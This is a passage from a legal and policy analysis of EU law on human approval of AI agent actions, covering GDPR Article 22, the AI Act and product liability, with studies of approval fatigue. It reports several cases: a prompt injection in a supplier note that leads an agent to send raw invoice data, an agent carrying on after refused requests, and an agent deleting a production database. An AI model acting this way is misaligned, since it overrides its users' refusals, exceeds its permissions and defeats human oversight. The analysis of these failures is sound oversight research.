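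Even an agent that is not high-risk may have to identify itself as AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people interacting with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, the notice must come at the start of the first interaction, and the duty does not apply to agents that only communicate with other machines. If a user's agent wrote to a hotel receptionist, the receptionist would need to know that it was an AI, but Article 50 does not require the user to have approved the message.

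### Whether the Act fits systems that choose their own steps

Lawmakers and scholars disagree about how well the Act works for agents. After Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the Commission's preliminary view in 2025, the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system might not cover agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. That omission is a weak reason to exclude agents, because "such as" introduces the list and the outputs need only be capable of influencing "physical or virtual environments". In April 2026, Virkkunen said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose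 AI systems*).

The criticisms in *Mind The Gap* (2026) are more serious. The paper calls the Act's static intended purpose a foundational flaw, because an agent finds new ways to reach its goal while running. It also argues that the distinction between provider and deployer collapses when a company takes an openly available language model, adds software that lets the model act in a loop, and connects it to a live database.

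Under the Act, a language model alone is not an AI system, as Nannini and colleagues point out, so an agent built on someone else's model is regulated separately from that model. The company in the example is the agent's provider and can also be its deployer.

The criticism of the intended purpose is harder to answer. Suppose an employer tells a scheduling agent to arrange all interviews by Friday, and the agent drops the applicants with the weakest CVs because there are too few slots. The agent is now selecting applicants, but Article 25 covers cases where a person decides to change a system's purpose, and nobody has done so here. An authority could argue that the employer's instruction changed the purpose, or that the provider should have foreseen this use and excluded it, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

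Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the requirements themselves, because they say Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and can stop or reverse it. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated what should trigger it, and some actions leave no safe earlier state to return to. The two views are compatible, since a law can apply to a system that cannot comply with it. Such agents would still fall under the Act, and providers would be barred from selling them for high-risk uses once the duties apply.

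Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that deployers must carry out the oversight measures providers specify, because the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. They probably understate the duty. Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to carry out those measures, which would make little sense if the measures were optional.

### Five agent actions under both laws

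In each case, the agent proposes the action and a person approves it. The last three involve a private user acting for personal reasons.

| Agent's action | Approver | Decision with a significant effect? | Controller and household exemption | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects job applicants | The employer's recruiter | Yes | The employer; no exemption | High-risk under point 4(a); the employer is the deployer |
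| Declines a loan | A bank employee | Yes | The bank; no exemption | High-risk under point 5(b); the bank is the deployer |
| Buys a flight for its user | The user | A legal effect, but the agent carries out the user's own choice | The exemption covers the user, but not the company running the agent | Not a listed use; the user is not a deployer |
| Deletes its user's files | The user | Possibly a serious loss, but not a decision about a person | As for the flight | As for the flight |
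| Posts a false complaint about a stranger | The user | Possibly serious harm, but probably not a decision | The user, perhaps jointly with the company; publication ends the exemption | As for the flight |

The answer for the loan changes if the borrower is a company. The Commission's draft guidelines leave company loans outside point 5(b), even when the assessment includes an owner who personally backs the loan. Article 22 has no such exclusion, so the owner could still argue that the bank made a significant decision about them by evaluating their personal data. If that argument succeeded, the bank would owe the owner protection under the GDPR even though its system is not high-risk under the AI Act.

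Deleting files at work can affect someone other than the person who approves it. If an official approves an agent's proposal to delete a benefit claimant's record, and payments stop as a result, the deletion may well amount to a decision about the claimant.

The lack of a rule on approval is most noticeable with the false complaint. The stranger can invoke the GDPR's rules on accuracy and erasure against the user, and perhaps national defamation law, but these do not depend on how carefully the user read the complaint. Article 22 becomes relevant if an organisation acts on the complaint. If a delivery platform automatically suspended the stranger because of it, the platform would have made its own decision, and the user's click would not count as the platform's human involvement.

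Article 22 directly governs approvals by people acting for an organisation when the action significantly affects someone else. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties will also apply to listed uses such as recruitment and consumer credit. When the affected person approves an organisation's decision, the law treats the approval as possible consent, not as a review. The tests for human review apply only by analogy to private users who approve purchases, deletions or posts. They can help to judge whether such a user really controlled the agent, but a user who approves without reading breaches neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's oversight duties.

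## What an approval click shows when tested against these rules

### What the approver sees

An approval prompt usually shows one step, often as a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper draws on, 80 involved users who let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information.

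Even a readable prompt can leave out a fact the user needs to make the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name looks harmless, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had ruled out.

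Many prompts also offer an option not to ask again. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of the company's coding agent had either chosen that option for shell commands or used a mode that skips all prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. Since 14 August 2026, an automated check has reviewed actions by default in new sessions on most individual and team plans, instead of the user being asked about each one. The user mostly sees a prompt when the check has blocked something and the agent cannot find another way.

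### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replacing the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so people protecting their own files might do better. But the low stakes do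 not explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start of a session.

In an independent experiment, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 proposed actions each, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe ones and refused 45%, over three times the share refused in Anthropic's test. But they had good reason to be suspicious, because unsafe proposals came up so often.

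Survey evidence suggests that inattention is common even among professionals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The types included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The share was still 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, compared with 43% among those who did not. The survey cannot show why, but it gives little support to the idea that knowing about a risk makes people check for it.

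Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how carefully people read requests.

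Experienced users use automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt more often. According to jc-aiwiki's notes on usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, the automatic approval rate was about 20% among new users and over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's report, adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be users adjusting the setting to their preferences.

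These users seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble, which can work but makes it easy to miss things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent operating a screen avoided manipulative website designs more often in 14 of 16 tasks. But eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Watching is also a poor fit for Article 22 of the GDPR, because a recruiter who watches rejections go out without stopping any has not weighed any of them.

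### The legal test applied to a prompt

When staff approve significant decisions about other people, a typical approval prompt has trouble with each of the regulators' conditions for meaningful human involvement.

A "deny" button gives the approver authority over one action, but perhaps not over the outcome. Agents often look for another way to finish the task after a refusal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on working. The problem could be less visible in recruitment. If a recruiter stops the agent from sending a rejection email, the applicant may hear nothing and still be off the shortlist. The recruiter has authority over the decision only if refusing puts the applicant back under consideration.

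A reviewer's competence depends partly on how the prompt is worded. An experienced recruiter can judge an applicant but probably not a database command that changes the status of 400 records. In its consultation draft of March 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, also expected reviewers to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results.

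The weakest point of an approval click is the information the reviewer receives. The usual prompt, such as "Send rejection to applicant 217", describes only what the agent is about to do. The reviewer also needs to know about the person affected and how the agent arrived at its proposal.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise 18 everyday actions by a simulated agent. Those who had to approve every action took 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action, and blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. A reviewer can notice in eight seconds that nobody asked the agent to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but reading a CV takes longer.

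An approval rate of 97% is only a reason to investigate whether the approver had real influence. The AP treats the number of overrides the same way.

### Four hundred rejections in an hour

Suppose an employer's agent proposes to reject 400 job applicants, and a recruiter reviews the proposals in an hour, or nine seconds each. The recruiter overrides two. Auditors later decide all 400 applications again without seeing the agent's proposals, and conclude that 20 of the proposed rejections were wrong. The recruiter therefore caught at most 10% of these errors, and at least 18 people were wrongly rejected.

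A regulator would probably classify nearly all of these rejections as solely automated decisions, mainly because nobody can read an application and consider anything the agent left out in nine seconds. The AP's draft quotes research on a similar arrangement at a large social network, where moderators had a few seconds for each item that an algorithm had flagged. The researcher concluded that the moderators' presence suggested human agency "when there is actually very little".

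The audit alone would not prove that the review was token, but the employer can no longer explain the two overrides by saying that the agent was nearly always right. A reviewer who had caught every error would have overridden the agent 20 times. Even if the audit had found no errors, a nine-second approval would still not count as a review.

If the decisions are solely automated, the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). With only 400 applications, it would struggle to show that automation is necessary for a contract. It has probably not offered the required safeguards either, because it believed a human was making the decisions.

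Other evidence could change the classification:

- The recruiter may have read the applications during the previous week and noted a view on each before seeing the agent's proposals. The hour of clicking would then be the last step of a real review.
- The job may require a nursing licence, and the screen may show whether each applicant has one. Nine seconds is enough to check a single fact, although the employer would have to explain the 20 errors and show that the recruiter could consider exceptions, such as a licence about to be issued.
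- The average may hide large differences. If the recruiter spent two seconds on each of 380 applicants, 142 seconds remained for each of the other 20. Article 22 concerns individual decisions, so those 20 might be human decisions and the other 380 automated ones.

The employer's case would be weaker if evidence showed that the recruiter had a target of 400 reviews an hour, or had overridden the agent only because two emails had the wrong name on them.

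A log entry recording that a user approved a rejection at 14:03 proves only that the user clicked. Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission website, asks whether organisations could show six months later what a reviewer saw and whether intervention was possible. One reply points out that such facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so a system has to capture them then. The thread has no official standing, but the problem is familiar to regulators. In its summary of the AP's concerns about its selection software, the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, wrote that meaningful human intervention was missing in some cases or had not yet been demonstrated. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

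### Is the agent's proposal already the decision?

The recruiter accepted 398 of 400 proposals. Under the SCHUFA ruling, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the agent may have already made the decision when it proposed a rejection.

An agent's proposal is in one respect closer to a decision than a credit score is, because the agent has already chosen the outcome and drafted the email, while a lender still has to work out what to do about a low score. The AP similarly writes in its draft that when a person only checks an algorithm's output, "the decision has essentially already been made". A paper of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, also describes the ruling broadly, as covering decisions that depend mainly on an automatically generated probability even when a human makes the final decision. If that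 is right, the employer cannot escape Article 22 by adding a recruiter who follows the agent.

But the AP adds that a thorough human analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. In its advice on the tax administration, it also accepts automated selection if a meaningful human review comes before any consequences, which would make little sense if every influential proposal were already a decision.

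In SCHUFA, the Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one company produces a score and another acts on it. That gap is also absent when an employer runs its own agent, because the employer is the controller for both the proposal and the rejection. The ordinary test for meaningful involvement already covers the employer's token reviews, so the analogy to SCHUFA adds nothing to the case of the recruiter who approves a rejection in nine seconds.

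The agent was right in 380 of 400 cases, so a perfect reviewer would have agreed with it 95% of the time, which a court might well describe as "almost all". The recruiter's agreement rate therefore does not make the analogy work. If agreement were the only test, more good reviewers would fail it as agents improved.

On balance, the analogy is weak for an employer's own agent. It is stronger for an outside company that ranks candidates on its own account and sells the rankings to many employers, because that company is in a similar position to SCHUFA. A company that only runs the agent on the employer's instructions is normally a processor, which handles data on the employer's behalf, and the duties in Article 22 fall on the controller.

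The hardest case is a recruiter who reads every application but still treats the agent's proposal as close to conclusive. The employer could test for this by having the recruiter decide a sample of applications before seeing the proposals. If the recruiter often changed a decision after seeing the proposal, the decisions depended heavily on the agent.

### When the click is supposed to be consent

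A click by the person affected cannot be a review by the controller, but it might be explicit consent under Article 22(2)(c). Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of someone's wishes, which they may give by a clear affirmative action. A click can be such an action, but whether it counts as consent depends on what the person clicked on.

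Suppose a lender's agent fills in a loan application and asks the customer, "Submit?" A customer who taps "yes" has agreed to apply for a loan but not to let software alone decide on it, and may not know that the decision will be made that way.

Now suppose the lender explains on the screen that software alone will decide, which data it will use, and what happens if it refuses the application. The lender also offers a decision by an employee within two days on the same terms. A customer who taps "let the software decide" has probably given explicit consent, because the request is specific to this decision and the customer is informed and has a real alternative. The consent would no longer be free if the alternative took six weeks, or if the lender quietly treated people who chose it less favourably. Job applicants are in an even weaker position, because many will fear that they won't get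 the job if they refuse consent.

The customer must also consent before the software decides. A customer who taps "accept" under a finished loan offer agrees to the terms of the loan but does not retroactively authorise the automated decision behind it.

An "always allow" button is a poor way to obtain explicit consent, because it covers future decisions that nobody has described yet. Anthropic found a related fault in its automated check, which sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as permission for a more drastic one. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, and requires the controller to be able to show that they consented. To do so, the lender would need to keep the text of the screen along with the record of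 the tap.

A hasty click matters less for consent than for human review. Reviewing a case means weighing it, so a recruiter who does not read it has not reviewed it. Consent is a permission, so a customer can give it quickly if the request was clear and the choice was real. But a lender that placed the request among dozens of routine prompts would have trouble arguing that the tap was unambiguous consent, given how people respond to such prompts.

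A customer who gives valid consent still keeps the safeguards for automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the Dutch authority sees an explanation of the decision as a way for the customer to use those safeguards.

### Approval designs compared

Designers have tried several ways to make approval less mechanical. The table applies them to the recruiter's 400 rejections.

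| Design | What it can improve | Effect on the 400 rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for consequential actions | Time and attention for each prompt | None, because every rejection is consequential |
| Approval of a whole plan | Control over the purpose and method | A human chooses the criteria, but nobody considers the individual applicants |
| Reasons and evidence with each request | Information | Helps if the recruiter has time to check them |
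| Delay before the action | A chance to step in before the effect | Helps only if someone uses the delay to review |
| Undo after the action | Repair | Comes too late to be involvement in the decision |
| Sampled audits | Knowledge of how often the agent and the reviewer are wrong | The decisions outside the sample stay as they were |

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent platform for scientific work that uses the first design. The agent may read anything and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before it submits a workflow or writes files outside the project, partly because it could otherwise change its own permission settings. This suits how people behave, since 77% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. The design's weakness is that it classifies each action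 separately, and in the invoice example the agent created the problem by writing an ordinary file.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people give whole plans more thought than single steps. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind or a wish for something different rather than a caught error. Users also approve a plan before the facts are known. A recruiter who agrees that the agent should reject everyone scoring below 60 has made a human decision about a rule, but the agent then applies it to people the recruiter has never considered. A compromise is to confirm at intervals. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming intermediate steps cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The time saved is not evidence of better review.

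Showing more information does help people to spot unsafe actions, at a price. Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, each with 20 participants:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
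| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two displays contained the same facts, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions. At 33.2 seconds each, 400 decisions would take about 3 hours and 41 minutes.

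An agent's account of its own process can mislead reviewers. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse. Seeing the CV passage that supposedly disqualifies an applicant would help a recruiter more than reading a fluent summary of how the agent ranked everybody.

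Delay and undo reduce the damage from a bad approval. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing users whether they can reverse an action and reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For a deleted file with a backup, undo may be better protection than a prompt. But undo may come too late for a rejected applicant, who may have taken another job before anyone reopens the case. If the employer held all rejections for a day and a second recruiter read them in that time, the review would come early enough to count.

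The AP's draft suggests auditing reviews by planting misleading outputs, having reviewers assess some cases without the algorithm's help, and adding to the queue some people the algorithm did not select. These measures can reveal a failing review and may keep reviewers alert. But if the employer carefully reviews 40 of the 400 rejections before sending them, the other 360 still depend on nine-second clicks.

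Replacing the human with an automated check may prevent the most harm. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, while the testers blocked 13.6%. But in an earlier evaluation it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The 89% catch rate is a good reason to prefer the automated check for a coding task, but accuracy makes no difference under Article 22, because a second machine that checks the first adds no human involvement.

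### Whether fewer prompts mean less oversight

Most of these designs reduce the number of prompts, and one could object that this simply removes human control. Yan's experiment gives the objection some support. It compared approval of every action with two alternatives that asked less often:

- Participants who approved every action saw 18 prompts and blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.
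- When a model let some actions through and passed on the rest, participants saw 10 prompts and blocked 54%. The model had passed on every action that went beyond the task, so these participants had the same chances to refuse.
- When participants set standing rules in advance, they saw about 11 prompts on average and blocked only about 40%.

Having fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Participants with standing rules mostly chose "ask" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other participants. However, an 18-action session may be too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic saw after 50 prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about a full working day.

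The objection is right that removing a prompt removes any chance that a person will stop that action. How much oversight is lost depends on how much attention the person was giving the prompt. If other users behave like Anthropic's testers, someone who has already answered 50 prompts stops about one dangerous command in 20, so removing the fifty-first prompt loses little oversight. Removing a prompt that people do read, such as a request to delete files, could lose a great deal.

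For decisions covered by Article 22, no prompt design can replace the time needed to review each applicant. In one hour, the recruiter can give 400 applicants nine seconds each or 30 applicants two minutes each. Two minutes for all 400 would take 13 hours and 20 minutes. An employer that will not pay for those hours can have the agent propose fewer rejections, or automate the rejections openly if it qualifies for an exception and provides the required safeguards.

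## Who answers for an agent action approved without real review

Suppose the employer keeps rejecting 400 applicants an hour, and someone it wrongly rejected wants compensation. A software company built the agent, the employer used it, and the recruiter clicked "approve". Both EU laws place responsibility mainly on the companies. They settle much less about a private user who approves an agent's action at home. That user's position depends mostly on product liability and national law.

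### The employer cannot blame the recruiter

Article 24 of the GDPR requires a controller to take measures to ensure that its processing complies with the regulation, and to update those measures where necessary. Like Article 5(2), it also requires the controller to be able to demonstrate compliance. According to the employer's logs, the recruiter spent nine seconds on each applicant. If the employer never looked at the logs, or looked and changed nothing, it has probably breached Article 24, regardless of what the recruiter was thinking.

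Article 82 lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR claim compensation from the controller. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for what caused the damage. In *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), the Court of Justice considered whether a controller can prove this by blaming an employee. A lawyer had objected to advertising from juris, a legal database company, but kept receiving leaflets addressed to him. The company replied that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions.

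The Court held that a controller must make sure its employees apply its instructions correctly, so it cannot excuse itself merely by pointing to an employee's negligence (paragraph 49). The controller has to prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage (paragraph 51). An employer that told its recruiter to read every application, but allowed only an hour for 400, could not prove this. If the recruiter had a month and still clicked approve without reading the applications, the employer would have to explain why its supervision did not catch this.

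The applicant has to prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. A breach alone does not count as damage, but slight damage is enough. If the recruiter's two overrides were both justified, 18 of the 398 rejected applicants should have stayed under consideration. A careful reviewer would have rejected the other 380 too, so they would have lost no money and would have to prove non-material damage. Even the 18 may struggle to show that they would have got the job. Courts also cannot increase the award for especially bad conduct by the employer (paragraph 60), so token review may cost an employer little in compensation.

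Fines can make up for this. The Court confirmed in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) that authorities can fine a company directly. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) explains that the breach can be committed by anyone acting in the course of the company's business and on its behalf, not only by a manager. The recruiter's clicks can therefore expose the employer to a fine, provided the breach was intentional or negligent.

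A company's response to a violation affects the size of its fine. Lauwereys (2026) reports in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that a Berlin court cut the company's fine from €14.5 million to €900,000 in June 2026 because it had cooperated and worked on a compliant system. An employer that finds token reviews in its logs therefore has a financial reason to fix them.

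### Who can be fined under the AI Act

Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the provider will answer for the design of oversight and the deployer for staffing and use. Both can be responsible for the same bad review, for example if the provider's screen hid the applicant's CV and the employer gave the reviewer nine seconds to decide.

The main list of fines for companies, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, includes breaches by providers, importers, distributors and deployers. The 2026 amendment added to it certain duties in Article 25, on cooperation along the supply chain. The list has no separate entry for overseers, so a self-employed recruiter who ranks candidates with a high-risk agent could be fined only as the deployer.

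The Act does not give the rejected applicant a right to compensation, so the applicant has to seek it under the GDPR or national law.

### The moral crumple zone

Even if the law holds the employer responsible, other people may blame the recruiter. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly blame someone who had limited control over the system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation.

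Elish argues that shared control is more complicated in practice, especially for accountability, than the reassuring idea that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine suggests.

Naming an overseer can invite this kind of blame. To stay outside Article 22, an employer has to argue that the recruiter really made the decisions, which makes the 18 mistakes look like the recruiter's. The recruiter's name is also next to every rejection in the log, while the manager who set the hourly target may not appear in it.

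There is also a good argument for formally naming a recruiter as overseer. The recruiter can then cite the deployer's duty of support under Article 26 of the AI Act when asking for more time, which is harder for someone who is simply the last to click. In the Amsterdam case, the court held the reviewers' lack of proven influence against Uber, not against the reviewers.

Naming an overseer is therefore harmful mainly when that person has no control over the decision. With nine seconds per applicant, the recruiter could have done very little differently, apart from refusing the task. If the recruiter had a month and read nothing, they deserve some of the blame, although the employer still owes the compensation.

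Private users are more exposed because they have no employer to answer for them, and nobody has to train them. When something goes wrong, the company behind the agent can reply that the user approved the action.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

That reply is weaker under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. (A May 2026 correction changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".) A 1985 directive still covers older products.

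An agent already on sale can come under the new rules later if an update changes it substantially, because it then counts as newly released. This could happen if an update let a company's calendar agent delete files, the original risk assessment had not foreseen that change, and the change made the agent more dangerous.

Under the directive, people can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Software is a product even if it runs in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone using an agent built by volunteers may have no manufacturer to sue.

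The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, which excludes much of what agents can do wrong:

| Action approved without reading | Does the directive cover the loss? | Where else responsibility may lie |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a job applicant | No, because discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough | The employer, under the GDPR |
| Buys the wrong flight | No, because the loss is purely financial | Usually the user has to pay, subject to contract and consumer law |
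| Deletes the user's family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective, but there may be no financial loss if the user can restore them free of charge | The provider, under its contract with the user |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the freelancer uses them for work | The provider, under its contract with the freelancer |
| Posts a false complaint about a stranger | Not for damage to reputation alone | The user, under national law, and perhaps the provider |

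Companies cannot claim for their own losses under the directive. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026. A European company in the same position would have to rely on its contracts or on national law.

### When an unread approval points to a defect

Suppose an agent asks to "clean up three folders", one of which holds the only copy of the user's photos, and the user approves without looking. If the photos are lost, the user still has to prove that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

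Under the directive, courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as operating machinery with a "lack of concentration". The preamble also says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider therefore could not defend itself just by pointing to a notice that agents make mistakes. It also could not rely on terms of service that make users responsible for everything they approve, because the directive prevents contracts from limiting the manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

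If the prompt had instead read "Permanently delete Family Photos: 2,140 files, no backup", a court might well find that the agent was not defective. The approval would then be good evidence that the agent did what its user told it to do.

The directive also helps users prove a defect. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, which might include its own tests of how often people approve dangerous prompts. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect unless the provider proves otherwise. The same presumption applies if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Article 14 of the AI Act could arguably be such a requirement for a high-risk agent, but most consumer agents are not subject to it.

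### The injured person's own fault

Even if the agent was defective, Article 13(2) lets a court reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person's fault also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who negligently failed to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

Under Article 13(1), however, a third party's act, such as approving the agent's action, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the person harmed. For example, a defective agent might destroy €2,000 worth of the user's data and €1,000 worth of a flatmate's. If a court attributed a quarter of the damage to the user's carelessness, it might award the user €1,500, but the flatmate could still claim the full €1,000 from the provider. (The directive sets no percentages.) A parent's compensation could also be reduced if their young child tapped "approve", because Article 13(2)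 includes the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), it would have strengthened the procedural position of people bringing non-contractual claims over damage caused by AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025.

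The stranger in the false complaint example must therefore rely mostly on national law, which differs between member states. The stranger also may not know whether the user wrote the complaint or only approved it.

EU politicians now disagree about whether to revive the proposal. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). On 22 October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

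Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act can prevent and punish harm but does not provide compensation for it. The Product Liability Directive provides for some compensation, but no common EU rule covers financial losses, damaged reputations and losses to businesses, which are among the most likely results of a bad approval.

### Does foreseeable over-reliance excuse the user?

EU law treats over-reliance as foreseeable, which may seem to mean that users are not at fault when they click out of habit. Providers of high-risk systems must account for automation bias, and manufacturers are expected to allow for inattention under the Product Liability Directive. Companies that sell agents also have reason to expect habitual approval, since Anthropic's users accept 97% of permission prompts.

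A German court has rejected a similar attempt to leave the checking to users. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction to a publisher that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, had falsely linked to subscription scams (Vetrugno (2026), *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly (Schneier (2026), *AI and Liability*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content.

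This supports the view that a company cannot defend itself against an injured third party's claim by saying its users should have checked. But the case did not involve an agent or an approval, and the court did not have to decide whether a user who failed to check was at fault. When an agent posts a complaint under its user's name, the complaint is also less clearly the company's own statement than a summary on Google's results page is.

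Foreseeability is therefore a strong argument against a provider that relies on the click as a complete defence, but it does not show that the user was blameless. Carmakers must expect some drivers to be tired, yet a driver who falls asleep is still at fault. Under Article 13(2), too, a product can be defective and its user careless at the same time.

The two rules are in some tension. If a product is defective because it made no allowance for ordinary inattention, and a court then cuts the compensation heavily because the user was inattentive, the user gains little from the first rule. Under Article 13(2), a court "may" reduce liability but does not have to, so the better approach is to reduce it only for carelessness beyond what the manufacturer should have planned for.

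The inference also fails if it starts from Article 22. Whether a decision was solely automated determines what a controller owes the person affected. If a court finds that the recruiter's review was a token one, it has decided that the applicants did not get a real human decision. That does not show the recruiter was careful, and approving 400 rejections without reading them would, if anything, suggest carelessness. The question does not arise for most consumer agents, because neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's oversight duties apply to their users.

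These objections show that regulation does not excuse the user, but whether the user is at fault depends on national law and on what a reasonable person would have done. The experiment in which 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command makes it harder to call such an approval unreasonable, though a court can still find that a common habit is careless.

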